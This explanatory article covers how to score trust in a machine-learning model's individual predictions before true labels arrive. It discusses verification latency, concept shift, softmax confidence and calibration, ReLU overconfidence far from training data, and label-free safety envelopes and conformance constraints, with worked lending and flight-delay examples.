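# Estimating trust in a model's individual predictions before the true answers are known

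## What does it mean to trust a prediction before its truth is known?

A trust score is a number attached to a single prediction of a machine-learned model, and it should rise with the chance that the prediction is right. Such scores exist because people usually have to use a model's predictions long before they can check them. Suppose a lender's model predicts in January that an applicant will repay a three-year loan. The lender has to decide that week, but may not learn of a default until a year later, and can confirm full repayment only when the last instalment is paid. Meanwhile, the model has rated thousands of other applicants. A credit officer who doubts one of those ratings must decide whether to rely on it or overrule it using only the application, the model and the old loans on which the model was trained.

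She lacks the *label*, the true output for an input, which here is whether the borrower repaid. The wait for a label varies widely between fields. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives 30 to 180 days for fraud decisions, which a dispute, a chargeback or an investigation eventually resolves, and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. The paper states these ranges without measuring them. At the short end, Marrs, Hickey and Black, in *The Impact of Latency on Online Classification Learning with Concept Drift*, mention a system that predicts whether a share will rise or fall by the next day's close, where the label always takes exactly one day. At the long end, *Modeling the Example Life-Cycle in an Online Classification Learner*, also by Marrs, Hickey and Black, uses the example of a 25-year mortgage. Failed mortgages get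 their labels early and sound ones only at the end, so a bank that retrains on the labels it has so far sees far too many failures. It could hold the failures back until the 25 years are up, but by then the examples may no longer reflect the housing market.

### Null, intermediate and extreme latency

Marrs and colleagues call the wait for the true class *verification latency*. If the model classifies a case at time $t_c$ and the true class becomes known at $t_v$, the latency is $t_v - t_c$. The latency depends on what one accepts as the truth. They point out that a diagnostic system built to imitate a medical expert has zero latency when it learns from cases the expert has already classified. If the system should instead predict the disease the patient really has, the latency lasts from the first record of the symptoms until someone establishes the correct diagnosis.

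Fahy and Yang (2023), in *An Evolving Population Approach to Data-Stream Classification with Extreme Verification Latency*, set out the usual grades of latency $L$. Latency is *null* when $L = 0$, *intermediate* when $0 < L < \infty$, and *extreme* when no label ever arrives after the initial training data. One deployment can mix all three, so *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), which deals with systems that must respond to shifting data, gives each prediction its own observation time $o_t$. This time may be any step from $t$ onward or infinity. At time $t$ the operator can learn only from past pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $o_i \le t$. A refused loan has $o_t = \infty$ because the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

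Papers use the term "extreme verification latency" inconsistently. *Data Stream Classification Guided by Clustering on Nonstationary Environments* (Souza, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reserves it for cases where the labels are never available. *Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) applies it wherever the truth is "not immediately available", which would include the lender and almost everybody else. *AiGAS-dEVL* (Arostegi, Bilbao and colleagues, 2024) uses both meanings. The difference matters when reading results, because the scores can eventually be checked only if the term is meant in the looser sense.

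A simulation by Marrs and colleagues suggests that waiting for late labels is not enough if the rules that produce them change in the meantime. They fed 9,000 artificial cases to a learner that updated itself as labels came back, and changed the rules twice. Delay did not harm accuracy while the rules stayed fixed. With both changes, and random delays averaging 2,000 time steps (many short, some very long), the learner settled at 54% accuracy, where the best possible figure was 77.9%. It did worse because it was learning from outdated labels. In the first batch after the second change, only 12% of the returning labels came from the rules then in force. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022) note in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* that a label may already be wrong when it arrives.

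### The task, and how to mark it

Let $f$ be a model trained on labelled examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$. Given a new input $x$, the model returns $f(x)$, but the label $y$ is unknown. A trust score is a function $s$ that ranks predictions using $x$, the model, the training examples and any unlabelled inputs seen since, but not $y$. If the prediction at $x$ is right and the one at $x'$ is wrong, then $s(x) > s(x')$ should hold as often as possible. When the model outputs a quantity, such as a flight delay in minutes, either "wrong" needs a tolerance or the score should rank predictions by the size of their errors. The user then picks a threshold, relies on the predictions that score above it and hands the rest to a person or a fallback rule.

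The obvious candidate for $s$ is the model's own confidence, but this works only to the extent that confidence is higher for the model's strong answers than for its weak ones. A score can also be computed without the model. Fariha and colleagues rate a case from its input attributes alone, partly because a driver who must take over from a faulty controller cannot wait for the controller's output, and partly because an auditor may have no access to the model.

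Judging whether to trust a single prediction differs from monitoring a model's average performance. If a lender knows that 90% of this month's predictions are probably right, the credit officer still does not know whether the prediction for the application on her desk is one of them. Ratings of single cases can be combined to assess a whole batch, as Fariha and colleagues note of their own method, but a batch average is not enough to rate each case.

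Once the true labels are known, anyone can check a trust score against them. Suppose a lender granted ten loans because a model predicted repayment, and each prediction received a trust score at the time. All ten loans have since ended, and three borrowers defaulted. The rows show these invented numbers, ordered from the most trusted prediction to the least.

| Rank | Trust score | Prediction | Error rate if the lender accepts down to this row |
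|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | 0% |
| 2 | 0.94 | right | 0% |
| 3 | 0.91 | right | 0% |
| 4 | 0.88 | wrong | 25% |
| 5 | 0.82 | right | 20% |
| 6 | 0.77 | right | 17% |
| 7 | 0.70 | right | 14% |
| 8 | 0.61 | wrong | 25% |
| 9 | 0.55 | right | 22% |
| 10 | 0.42 | wrong | 30% |

The first measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for errors. It is the chance that a random right prediction scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven right and three wrong predictions make 21 right-wrong pairs. The default at rank 4 has three right predictions above it, the one at rank 8 has six, and the one at rank 10 has all seven. So 16 of the 21 pairs are in the proper order, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76. A score that ordered the loans at random would average 0.5, and a perfect one would reach 1.

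The last column of the table gives the second measure, a curve of error rate against *acceptance rate*, the share of predictions that pass the threshold. (Work on selective prediction often calls this share "coverage", which has a different meaning in work on prediction intervals.) With a threshold of 0.65, the lender accepts seven of the ten predictions and one of them is wrong, an error rate of 14%. Rank 4 is then a missed error, a wrong prediction that was not flagged, and rank 9 is a false alarm, a correct prediction that was flagged. With a perfect ordering, the lender could accept seven predictions with no errors, while a useless ordering would give an expected error rate of 30% at any threshold.

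The curve is more useful than AUROC for someone who has to set a threshold. AUROC doesn't account for how often the model is wrong overall. A score can have an AUROC of 0.76 whether the model is wrong 30% of the time or 1% of the time, but the lender's losses would be very different. AUROC also doesn't show where the ordering fails. Here it fails near the top, so a lender who can tolerate an error rate of at most 10% must stop after three loans.

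Both measures are also unstable when errors are few. If the fourth borrower had repaid, the same scores would have given an AUROC of 15/16, or 0.94. Judging a trust score for a model that rarely makes errors therefore takes many labelled cases.

### Why predictions go wrong

Some errors come from noise in the labels. Two applicants can submit identical forms, and one of them then loses his job and defaults. In the artificial worlds that Marrs and colleagues built, the noise ran from 19.5% to 22.1%, so even a model that had learned the exact rules could be right at most about 80% of the time. The new input alone doesn't reveal this noise, but the training labels can. If a third of the past applicants who resembled the new one defaulted, a prediction of repayment deserves limited trust, however familiar the application looks. That estimate holds as long as the old labels still describe the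 present.

Other errors come from having too little training data near $x$, and these are the ones that can be detected from the inputs. Fariha and colleagues trained a model to predict flight delays on data that happened to contain only daytime flights. For all of those flights, the arrival time minus the departure time was very close to the flight's duration. This relationship fails for overnight flights, which land at an earlier clock time than they took off, and the model's mean absolute error more than quadrupled on them. Such flights can be identified by checking the relationship among the three attributes, without knowing any delays. However, an unusual input only suggests an error and doesn't establish one. The training flights in their illustration were also short, so a long daytime flight would look unusual, but the model handled long daytime flights very well.

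*Covariate shift* is a change in how often different inputs occur while the relation between input and label stays the same. It hurts a model's accuracy when it brings in cases that the training data hardly covered, as the overnight flights did. If it only brings more of the cases the model already handles well, it can raise the average accuracy.

The remaining cause is *concept shift*, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Writers on data streams call this "real drift" and use "virtual drift" when only the inputs change. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, treat a change in how common each class is separately, because it can alter accuracy and precision even when the model's decision boundary is as good as before. In simulations of concept shift by Marrs and colleagues, the true rules from before the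 shift classified only 32.1% of cases correctly after it, compared with 80.5% for the new true rules.

A trust score $s$ cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and true answers if nothing it uses reflects that change. Suppose two worlds have the same training data and the same stream of new inputs, but in one of them the relation has reversed for a certain group of applicants. The predictions that are right for that group in one world are wrong in the other, yet $s$ must give every applicant the same score in both because it draws on nothing that differs between them. Redesigning $s$ cannot solve this problem, but an outside assumption or some fresh labels might.

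Experiments support this. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, built a statistical replica of a survey on mental health among technology workers, with a classifier that predicted who had sought treatment. They then gradually weakened the link between "my condition interferes with my work" and seeking treatment, while leaving the inputs unchanged. By the time the link had half its original strength, the classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) had fallen from 0.78 to below 0.70. Three families of input monitors gave no reliable alarm, and the few alerts were unrelated to the size of the change. The classifier's AUROC also fell, from 0.85 to 0.74, but this AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks people who sought treatment above people who did not, and does not evaluate a trust score.

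Solozobov ran a similar test on 1.37 million loans from the platform Lending Club and found that a pure concept shift did not change his four label-free indicators at all. This result was inevitable because the injected shift did not alter any of the data used to compute the indicators. The test confirms the logic but does not show how often real shifts are this pure. Many probably are not, since a recession, for example, changes both who applies for loans and which applicants default. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a change in the inputs can be detected without labels, whether or not the relation between inputs and outcomes also changes, but a change in that relation alone cannot. Even when both change, the detector picks up only the change in the inputs, so a lender cannot tell from an alarm whether the old predictions still hold.

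### Learners that adapt without labels

Some stream learners try to follow a changing relation with no labels after the start, relying on one of those outside assumptions. *Comparative Analysis of Extreme Verification Latency Learning Algorithms* (Umer and Polikar, 2020) compares several of them. COMPOSE, one of the best known, uses a small labelled set to label the first unlabelled batch. It then draws a shape around the points of each class, shrinks the shape, and keeps the points still inside it as the labelled set for the next batch. SCARGC sorts each batch into clusters and gives each cluster the class of the nearest cluster from the previous batch.

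The assumption is that change is gradual. In the strict version, each class must overlap substantially with its own position one step earlier. Umer and Polikar describe a weaker condition, "limited drift", which allows gaps as long as each class's new points lie closer to its own old points than to any other class's. Fahy and Yang also explicitly assume that the relation between input and label changes only when the inputs also change, which rules out pure concept shift.

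Learners can predict very accurately where the assumption holds. One of Fahy and Yang's test streams has four classes that rotate, so each gradually moves into a region that another used to occupy. The correct label for a given region changes completely, yet four different learners still reach an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.99 because they track the clusters as they move. On two other four-class streams, the same learners score between 0.19 and 0.33, while random guessing among equally common classes would score about 0.25. On the only real stream in the comparison, which records the typing rhythms of four people, they score between 0.73 and 0.85.

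Researchers computed these scores by withholding the labels from the learner and then checking its predictions against them. A deployed learner has no such check, and Arostegi and colleagues observe that nothing then indicates whether an adaptation worked. If two classes trade places between batches, this kind of learner will mislabel both and use the wrong labels to build its next labelled set.

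This is why adapting a model and rating a prediction are separate problems. The stream learner replaces $f$ with a new model and labels every case without indicating which labels to doubt, whereas a trust score leaves $f$ unchanged and is meant to identify where it fails. Fahy and Yang's method can do some of both. It represents each class by a set of small spheres in the input space, and when a new point falls outside all of them, it can return "unrecognised" instead of a class. That answer acts as a crude two-valued trust score based on whether data are sparse near $x$. It doesn't flag a point well inside a sphere whose label is out of date.

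## Why is the model's own confidence not enough?

Most classifiers already attach a number between 0 and 1 to each answer, so using that number as the trust score costs nothing. It comes from a function called *softmax*. A classifier with $K$ classes first computes a raw score $z_k$, or *logit*, for each class. Softmax then turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

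Suppose a lender's model predicts whether applicants will repay on time, repay late or default, and it gives one applicant raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for these outcomes. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model therefore predicts repayment on time with a confidence of 0.67.

This result depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 would give the same three probabilities, even though low scores for all three classes might be a sign that the application fits none of them.

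A plain regression model doesn't output a confidence score, as a classifier does with softmax. The flight-delay model of Fariha and colleagues outputs only a number of minutes, so a forecast of 20 minutes looks the same for a daytime flight as for an overnight flight, where the model's errors are far larger. The model's average error on past flights is a single number for all flights, so it cannot rank forecasts by reliability. To estimate the error for each flight, an airline would need an additional method, such as a model that also predicts the spread of possible delays.

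### Calibration and temperature

Does a confidence of 0.67 mean a 67% chance of being right? Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every $p$, predictions with confidence $p$ are right with probability $p$. To measure how far a model falls short, they sort $n$ labelled predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

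$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, suppose a model makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.90 and gets 80% of them right, and makes 40 with confidence 0.60 and gets 65% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$, or 8%.

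Guo and colleagues typically found an average gap of 4 to 10 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in the image and text classifiers of the time. The largest gap was 16.5 points, for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. That network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, partly because training can still reduce the loss by raising confidence after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly.

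Their remedy was *temperature scaling*, which divides every raw score by the same number $T$ before applying softmax. The user picks the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled cases held out from training. With $T = 2$, the applicant's scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.67 to 0.51. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Dividing the scores by a positive number keeps them in order, so the predicted class stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the raw scores has this property. They also warn that when labels are few, the model may get every held-out case right, in which case the best-fitting temperature is zero and every confidence is pushed to 100%. For language models, they cite findings that calibration is fairly good after the initial training on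 text, but that step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning can both damage it.

Better calibration does not necessarily mean a better ranking. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap $\Delta$ between the higher and the lower raw score:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta / T}}$$

A larger gap gives a higher confidence at any temperature, so rescaling does not change the order of the predictions, the AUROC for errors, or the curve of error rate against acceptance rate. A lender who accepts the 70% of predictions with the highest confidence accepts the same loans as before and gains only a more accurate confidence value at the threshold. A score can be perfectly calibrated without ranking the predictions at all. If seven of ten predictions are right and all ten get a score of 0.70, the ECE is zero and the AUROC is 0.5.

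With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how predictions rank by confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. Image A has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, while image B has one class at 0.40 and three at 0.20. At a temperature of 1, A has the higher confidence. At 0.3, B's confidence is 0.77 and A's is 0.59, because a low temperature gives more weight to the second most likely class relative to the less likely ones, and in A that class is almost as likely as the first.

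This reordering may not help much in practice. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tried temperature scaling on three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-100. It reduced the calibration error for all three but hardly improved the ranking. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved the ranking most.

### Confidence far from the data

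A temperature fitted on familiar cases is unreliable for very unfamiliar ones. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that in ReLU networks, a common type, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move further from the training data. A ReLU network applies the function $\max(0, t)$ to its intermediate values, which divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the raw score of class $k$ is a linear function of the input, $f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$.

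Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Since there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gap between classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

The gap between the top class's score and every other class's score grows without limit, so softmax gives the top class a probability that approaches 1. In a two-class model, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature delays this but doesn't prevent it.

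The proof requires that no two classes have the same $v$ within a region, a condition Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network will almost always satisfy. The result holds in all directions except the few in which the leading classes tie. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

Business data are more exposed to this problem. A logistic regression is the simplest case, with a single region. If a clerk enters an applicant's income in cents instead of dollars, the income term becomes a hundred times larger, and the model can predict near-certain repayment for a doubtful application. A lender can prevent this particular error by capping incomes at a plausible maximum.

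The theorem describes the limit, so it doesn't give the distance at which confidence becomes excessive or imply that confidence rises steadily with distance. It also doesn't show that the confident answers are wrong, since an applicant with an enormous income may well repay.

Some other designs avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues show that if a network's scores fade with distance from the training points, its confidence in each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$ far from those points. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence on distant inputs.

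### Calibration under shift

Calibration can also fail on ordinary inputs. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out cases and the new ones come from the same distribution. Suppose a lender's predictions with confidence 0.90 are right 90% of the time. Half of them are for salaried applicants and are right 98% of the time, while the other half are for self-employed applicants and are right 82% of the time. If an advertising campaign then causes a pure covariate shift by bringing in only self-employed applicants, predictions with confidence 0.90 will be right 82% of the time.

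*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse under distribution shift. More recently, Rabanser and Papernot measured how well confidence ranks predictions, rather than calibration error. They tested models on increasingly corrupted photographs, and a cancer detector on images from a hospital system absent from its training data. As the shift grew, the ranking by confidence fell further short of a perfect one.

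Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, had found a similar decline and linked it to accuracy. Less accurate classifiers tend to be worse at ranking their correct predictions above their errors, with or without a shift, and shift makes classifiers less accurate. The ranking still had some use, however. One of their image classifiers was right on 80.8% of clean images but only 58.9% of mildly corrupted ones, and a user could get back to 80.8% by accepting only the most confident 52% of the corrupted images. Finding that new threshold took labels, and correcting calibration without labels requires assumptions about the shift.

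### A baseline that is hard to beat

Despite these problems, confidence is a strong trust score. In theory, ranking predictions by their largest softmax probability is the best possible ranking if the softmax probabilities match the true class probabilities given the input, though real models only approximate that condition.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared the model's confidence with scores from several separate research fields on six image collections. Some test images resembled the training images, while others were corrupted, showed unfamiliar varieties of a known class or belonged to new classes. One score came from ConfidNet, an added network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Others used the distance from the training data, or came from classifiers trained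 with an option to abstain. The researchers judged each score by the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds.

No competitor beat softmax confidence across the benchmark's whole range. On animal photographs from camera traps, the average error rate was 6.2% with softmax confidence and 14.3% with ConfidNet. ConfidNet did better on microscope slides of tissue, by 0.5% to 1.0%. The main exceptions were images of new classes. When these came from a completely different context, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, scores designed for out-of-distribution inputs did best.

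Jaeger and colleagues also found a rounding problem that can make alternatives to softmax confidence look better than they are. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, softmax rounds very high probabilities to exactly 1, so predictions with different raw scores get the same confidence. For one highly accurate image classifier, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

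Later comparisons mostly agree, but show that softmax is not always the best use of the raw scores. Cattelan and Silva examined 84 classifiers of everyday photographs and found that other formulas based on the raw scores gave considerable gains over softmax confidence for 58 of them. For the other 26, no such formula clearly beat it. With softmax confidence, the worst classifier's error rate never fell below 5%, however few predictions the user accepted. A better formula subtracts the average raw score, divides by a measure of the scores' overall size and takes the largest result. This formula reached a 2% error rate with 55% of predictions accepted. Tuning its one parameter took fewer than 500 labelled images.

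Choosing the temperature to improve ranking rather than calibration also gave most of this gain on the worst classifier. The classifiers with the most room for improvement tended to be underconfident, so overconfidence did not explain the poor rankings. The underconfidence may arise because some modern training methods deliberately soften the labels.

Adding a second source of information has given mixed results. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, combined softmax confidence with a separate out-of-distribution score, each with its own threshold. This helped notably when new inputs were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, scored images by whether the model's answer stayed the same after small changes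 to the input. On clean images, this score ranked errors worse than softmax confidence did in every family of models they tried. For one family, the score's AUROC was 0.057 lower than that of softmax confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

### Errors among cases of equal confidence

A new trust score can be useful even if it is worse than confidence overall, because a user can combine the two. What it must do is predict errors among cases of equal confidence. If $c$ is the confidence and $s$ the new score, the chance of being right given both must differ from the chance given $c$ alone:

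$$P(\text{right} \mid c, s) \neq P(\text{right} \mid c)$$

To test this, one sorts labelled predictions into narrow bins by confidence and computes, within each bin, the AUROC of $s$ for separating right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose a bin holds 100 salaried and 100 self-employed applicants from the earlier example, all with confidence 0.90. Confidence cannot separate the 180 right predictions from the 20 wrong ones. A score of 1 for salaried applicants and 0 for self-employed ones has an AUROC of 0.72 in this bin, so it adds information.

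Comparing overall AUROCs would not establish whether a score adds information beyond the model's confidence. For example, the square of the confidence adds nothing, yet it has the same AUROC as the confidence itself. The confidence bins also have to be narrow, or a score may do well just by reflecting the differences in confidence that remain inside them.

Kalita and Singh grouped images by the gap between the two highest raw scores, then checked whether errors within each group were more common where small changes to the image moved the raw scores further. On clean images, the AUROC within groups was 0.515, barely better than chance. On images with added noise, the amount of movement did add information about errors, and it added more where softmax was more overconfident.

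Rabanser and Papernot describe another version of the test, in which a second model is trained to predict whether the first one is right. If the second model identifies errors better than the first model's confidence does, then that confidence leaves out some information about which predictions are wrong. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the second model may be too weak.

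Both tests need labels, so a lender can run them only on loans that have already ended. A score that passes on those loans may still fail on new ones. Kalita and Singh found a gain under noise, but it did not carry over to types of shift absent from training.

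## Can a safety envelope mark where predictions hold?

A safety envelope is a region of inputs inside which a system should behave as it did when its makers built it. They can learn the region from past data or derive it by proof. To rate a prediction, a user checks whether the new input lies inside the envelope and, if not, how far outside. This check requires no labels, and its simplest form doesn't require the model either. An envelope could therefore supplement a classifier's confidence or supply a trust score for a plain regression model.

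### An envelope for a robot's sensors

*Safety Envelope for Security* (Tiwari, Dutertre and colleagues, 2014) used envelopes to detect spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a vehicle false sensor readings. The vehicle was the LandShark, an electric ground robot with GPS, wheel odometers and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation. Some of these sensors give overlapping information. For example, the GPS and the odometers both give a speed, so falsifying the GPS position makes the two speeds disagree, even when each looks plausible on its own.

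To find such relations automatically, the researchers recorded normal drives in a matrix $Y$, with a row for each moment and a column for each quantity. They then looked for weighted sums of the columns that stayed close to zero. If $v$ is a list of weights whose squares sum to 1, and $v$ is an eigenvector of $Y^TY$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$\|Yv\|^2 = v^T(Y^TY)\,v = \lambda$$

The left side adds up the squares of the weighted sum over all recorded moments, so a small eigenvalue means the weighted sum stayed near zero throughout. An exact linear relation would have an eigenvalue of zero if the sensors had no noise. Tiwari and colleagues kept the eigenvectors with eigenvalues up to 0.2. They bounded each weighted sum by its smallest and largest values in normal driving.

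Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data with many columns, usually does the reverse. It keeps the directions in which the data vary most, which preserve most of the differences between rows, and discards the rest. The high-variance directions are the wrong ones for an alarm. Suppose the robot drove at up to 2 metres per second during the recording, and its GPS speed $g$ and wheel speed $w$ never differed by more than 0.1. Bounds on $g + w$ would only reflect the robot's speed during the recording, and a drive at 3 metres per second would break them even if both sensors were accurate. Bounds on $g - w$ would still hold on that drive if the sensors kept agreeing, but a false GPS reading could break them immediately. When the researchers added the high-variance directions to their envelope, false alarms increased.

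With a single envelope for all kinds of driving, the combinations that involved GPS varied too much to keep, and the detector missed every GPS attack. The method therefore learns a new envelope from the next 20 samples whenever the readings fit none of the existing ones. The LandShark ended up with five envelopes, including one for standing still.

The researchers learned the five envelopes from about 800 seconds of driving and tested them on two other drives of about 200 seconds each, with no false alarms. The detector caught a GPS shift of about 8 metres but missed one of 0.8 metres. It caught an extra 1 metre per second on the wheel speed but missed an extra 0.1. The inertial unit's rotation readings were so noisy that the detector missed even a false 100 radians per second. Averaging the readings over half a second instead of a tenth let it detect a false 5 radians per second. An envelope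 can detect small errors only where the normal data contain a tight relation, and an attacker can try to stay within the range it still allows.

Tiwari and colleagues also warn that an envelope learned on a road will probably give many false alarms on sand. Rating predictions is harder than detecting faults, because an input that breaks a relation makes a prediction worse only if the model relied on that relation. If two speedometers disagree, the disagreement is itself the fault the monitor is meant to find.

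### Constraints on a table of data

Fariha and colleagues carried the idea over to predictions. Their *conformance constraint* is a bound on an arithmetic combination of input attributes that nearly all training rows satisfy. They call the combination a *projection*:

$$F(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_mx_m$$

If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $F$ over the training data, the constraint is

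$$\mu - 4\sigma \le F(x) \le \mu + 4\sigma$$

The LandShark's bounds are the smallest and largest training values, so one unusual row can move them a long way. Bounds based on the mean and standard deviation are less sensitive to such a row. If the values of $F$ follow a normal distribution, about 99.99% of them lie inside these bounds.

For an input outside the bounds, let $e(x)$ be the distance to the nearer bound. Inside, $e(x)$ is zero. The violation is

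$$\text{viol}(x) = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{e(x)}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is 0 anywhere inside the bounds and approaches 1 far outside. Subtracting it from 1 gives a trust score.

As an example, the table lists the flights from the first section, four daytime and one overnight. The last column gives the difference in minutes.

| Flight | Departure | Arrival | Duration (min) | Arrival − departure − duration |
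|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 14:30 | 18:20 | 230 | 0 |
| Training 2 | 09:05 | 12:15 | 195 | −5 |
| Training 3 | 10:20 | 12:20 | 115 | 5 |
| Training 4 | 11:10 | 13:05 | 117 | −2 |
| New, overnight | 22:30 | 06:10 | 458 | −1438 |

The four training values have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 3.64, so the bounds are roughly −15.1 and 14.1. The overnight flight falls below the lower bound by about 1,423 minutes, or 391 standard deviations, so its violation is practically 1. A flight with a difference of 20 minutes would exceed the upper bound by 5.9 minutes, or 1.63 standard deviations, giving a violation of 0.80.

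Bounds on a single attribute would be much weaker. Over the same four flights, arrival times have a mean of 14:00 and a standard deviation of about two and a half hours. The lower bound would be shortly before 04:00, so an arrival at 06:10 would pass.

Fariha and colleagues find projections with the same kind of eigenvector calculation that the spoofing monitor uses, after adding a column of ones to the data so that a relation can include a constant. They prove that if two projections are strongly correlated, some weighted combination of them varies less than either one. This combination also gives a higher violation to any row that goes against the trend. The calculation takes a few seconds even for tables with 6 million rows.

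Unlike the spoofing monitor, this method keeps the high-variance projections too, but gives them less weight. The total violation is a weighted average over all the projections, with weights $\gamma_k$ that sum to 1:

$$\text{total}(x) = \sum_k \gamma_k\,\text{viol}_k(x), \qquad \gamma_k \propto \frac{1}{\log(2 + \sigma_k)}$$

Suppose the only constraints were those on the difference and the arrival time, with weights of 0.74 and 0.26. The overnight flight breaks the first completely and satisfies the second, so its total would be 0.74. If the airline recorded times in hours instead of minutes, the standard deviations would shrink, the weights would become 0.68 and 0.32, and the same flight would score 0.68. A threshold on the total therefore makes sense only for a fixed choice of units.

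The projections can also be hard to interpret. On the full flight data, the method found that 0.7 × arrival − 0.7 × departure − 0.14 × duration − 0.07 × distance was close to zero. This combines two sensible relations, that duration equals arrival time minus departure time and that a plane takes about 0.12 minutes to fly a mile. A companion tool called ExTuNe helps users see which attributes caused a violation. It replaces one attribute with its training average and counts how many others also need changing before the violation disappears. If the count is $k$, the attribute's share of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$.

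Some relations hold only within a category. A lender's mortgages and car loans, for instance, may each have a steady but different ratio of loan to income. For every categorical attribute with at most 50 values, the method splits the training rows by value and learns separate constraints for each group. It rates a new row by the constraints of its group. A value that never occurred in training gives a violation of 1, the worst possible score. If the training flights all took place in May, June or July, an August flight would get this score even if it was otherwise ordinary.

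### Two models that agree only by day

Why should a broken constraint make a prediction less trustworthy? Fariha and colleagues answer with the idea of an *unsafe tuple*, where a tuple is one row of a table. Let $D$ be the training inputs, $Y$ their labels and $C$ the class of functions from which the learner chooses, such as all linear functions. An input $t$ is unsafe if $C$ contains two functions $f$ and $g$ with

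$$f(D) = g(D) = Y \quad\text{but}\quad f(t) \ne g(t)$$

The two functions make different predictions for $t$, but the training data give no reason to prefer either function because both reproduce every training label.

Suppose two models predict flight delay, with times in minutes after midnight, one as 0.1 × arrival and the other as 0.1 × (departure + duration). Their predictions differ by a tenth of the quantity in the last column of the table. On the four training flights, they are never more than half a minute apart, and they would be identical if the daytime relation were exact. For the overnight flight, the first model predicts a delay of 37 minutes and the second predicts 180.8, and more daytime flights would not help an airline decide between them.

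The same two models show a weakness of the violation score. They disagree by 2 minutes on the flight with a difference of 20 minutes and by almost 144 minutes on the overnight flight, yet the violations are 0.80 and 1. The violation levels off after a few standard deviations, while the disagreement keeps growing in proportion to the difference. For a regression model, the raw excess may be a better guide to the size of a possible error.

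Fariha and colleagues prove that there is an ideal constraint, which all unsafe inputs and no others break. It requires all functions in $C$ that fit the training data to agree at $t$, so it mostly restates the definition of an unsafe input. A second result is closer to practice. If a projection $F$ is zero on every training row and $f$ is a linear model that fits the labels, then $f + F$ is also linear and fits equally well. The two models disagree wherever $F$ is not zero, so every input that breaks the constraint $F = 0$ is unsafe. Low-variance projections are the noisy version of this case.

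How much the definition excludes depends on $C$. If $C$ can fit anything, every new input $t$ is unsafe, because one can take any function that fits the training data and change its value at $t$ alone. If $C$ contains only linear functions and the labels are noisy, usually no function in $C$ reproduces every label, so there are no two fitting functions that disagree and no input is unsafe. Fariha and colleagues concede that their definition is liberal, because it ignores how likely a learner is to find either of the two disagreeing functions. They propose replacing exact agreement with approximate agreement for noisy data. One practical substitute is to train several models and compare their answers.

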